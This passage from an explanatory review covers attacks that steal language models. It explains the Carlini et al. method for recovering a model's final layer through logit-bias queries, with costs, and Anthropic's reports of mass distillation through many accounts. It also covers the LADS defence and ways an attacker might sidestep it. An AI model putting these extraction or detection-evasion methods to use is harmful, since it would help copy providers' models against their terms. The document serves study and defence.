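which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. LoRD leaves this out, which also saves the memory needed for a second set of weights. The scores above cover only the tasks being copied, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Testing the PIQA clone on translation, before and after the attack, would help.

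### Recovering the last layer

Fine-tuning copies what a model does. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the weights themselves. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g(x), by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W · g(x).

Since h is much smaller than l, the logits cannot vary freely. If h were 2, every list of logits would be a combination of the same two lists, and a third answer would add no new direction. The attacker therefore sends more than h random prompts and counts the independent directions in the answers. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true h. The same calculation gives W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

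Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias B to tokens of their choice. A large bias pushes four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the usual top token R. If yᵢ is the returned log-probability of a chosen token i and zᵢ is its original logit, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query thus reveals four logits relative to R, and the whole matrix takes about h × l / 4 queries. For OpenAI's ada, with h = 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, this is 13 million, consistent with the reported figure of under 20 million. The queries are very short, so they cost little:

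| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed all five values of h. Carlini and colleagues write in one passage that the full-layer attack worked on all five models, but according to their results table, they carried it out only on ada and babbage.

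The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), or 2% of the total, and an attacker cannot generate text with it alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond this layer. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) discusses a refinement that narrows the unknown matrix to an orthogonal one (a rotation or reflection), and looks for signs of a narrow layer underneath.

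### What developers report about distillation

Companies that sell access to language models have reported extraction on a much larger scale, which they call distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post from February, accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives Anthropic's breakdown:

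- DeepSeek made over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, and rewriting politically sensitive questions to satisfy censors.
- Moonshot made over 3.4 million, aimed at reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision.
- MiniMax made over 13 million, aimed at coding and tool use.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later report in which Anthropic named seven companies. All the figures below are Anthropic's.

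| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together. In the later report, Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and fine-tuned its Qwen models on the results. A clone trained this way learns from the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

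Spreading the exchanges over many accounts can make each account look ordinary. The June letter describes almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, with an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. At the peak in the later report, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 each, which is easier to notice.

In a February letter to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI says that Chinese companies have moved from collecting reasoning to longer processes that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train on preferences between answers. OpenAI also says in the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that these companies use third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

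Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic holds the evidence. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. When CNBC asked about the Alibaba claims, a spokesperson gave no further details. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and says that distillation is common across the industry. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies in Anthropic's later report. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

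Even if the counts are correct, they do not show how many answers went into training or how much those answers improved the rival models. Anthropic says one proxy network mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer requests. It also says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot may or may not have also trained on those replies.

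Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whether they do probably depends on which answers the attacker collects. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a clone on a victim's answers to safety prompts, its toxicity score on one data set fell from 7.92 to 4.87, and LoRD lowered it to 3.55. An attacker who collects only coding answers would have no answers to safety prompts to train on.

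A watermark could give outsiders testable evidence of copying. The provider secretly favours certain tokens, and a clone trained on the answers may inherit the preference. LoRD weakens this evidence because the clone trains partly on its own text. In a test with Llama3-70B as the victim, the watermark was generally harder to detect in LoRD clones than in clones from ordinary fine-tuning, unless LoRD gave a large weight to the victim's exact words.

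### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

Detectors that examine one account at a time can miss an attacker who uses thousands. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a defence by Diao and colleagues, makes the answers given to different accounts less independent of each other instead of trying to identify the attacker.

A language model uses random numbers ε to choose its tokens, so its answer to a prompt q is a fixed function G(q, ε). Normally, each request gets new random numbers. With LADS, the provider handles a request in four steps:

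1. It assigns the prompt to a bucket of prompts with similar meanings.
2. It adds one to this account's counter for that bucket.
3. It uses the bucket and the counter to look up a secret seed, which generates ε.
4. It runs the unchanged model with these random numbers.

A customer who asks three similar questions from one account gets three different seeds, and so three independent answers of the usual quality. If an attacker asks one question from 50 new accounts, each account's counter is at one, so all 50 answers are the same. The attacker pays for 50 answers but could have stored the first one and reused it for free.

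Diao and colleagues bound the generalisation error of a clone of a model that takes no prompts. When K accounts each collect T independent answers, the bound shrinks like 1/√(KT). Under LADS it shrinks only like 1/√T, which makes it about seven times as large with 50 accounts. For prompts that fall into N buckets, the bound under LADS shrinks like 1/√(NT), which shows a disadvantage for the attacker only if N is much smaller than K. Their image experiment used 50 accounts and divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 250 buckets of four, so the theorem does not explain the damage they measured there.

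That damage depended strongly on how closely the provider coupled the accounts. Diao and colleagues measured the distance between the clone's images and real ones with a score called FID. The score rose from 8.50 without the defence to 29.8 with full coupling, but only to 9.20 when they set both the shared part of the random noise and the accuracy of the buckets to 0.7.

In the language experiments, prompts in the same bucket shared a seed with probability 0.7:

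| Test | Clone | Before training | Independent answers | Answers under LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

The clones kept 56% to 81% of their gains under LADS, so it slows the copying without preventing it. Both versions of each clone trained for two epochs on answers to the same prompts, but under LADS many of the answers were close to repeats. The versions trained on independent answers gained 5 to 13 percentage points more, and reusing the same answers for more training may not provide that extra gain.

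An attacker might avoid much of the effect by sending all questions on one topic through the same account. The counter then rises with each question, and the answers are independent again. Diao and colleagues recognise this possibility but think the secret buckets would be very difficult to work out. But the attacker may not need the exact buckets, because sorting prompts by topic with any public embedding model (which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning) could be close enough. Asking many different questions once each would also reduce the overlap. A provider could respond with broader buckets, but the prompts in each bucket would then differ more, so the shared random numbers would have less effect.
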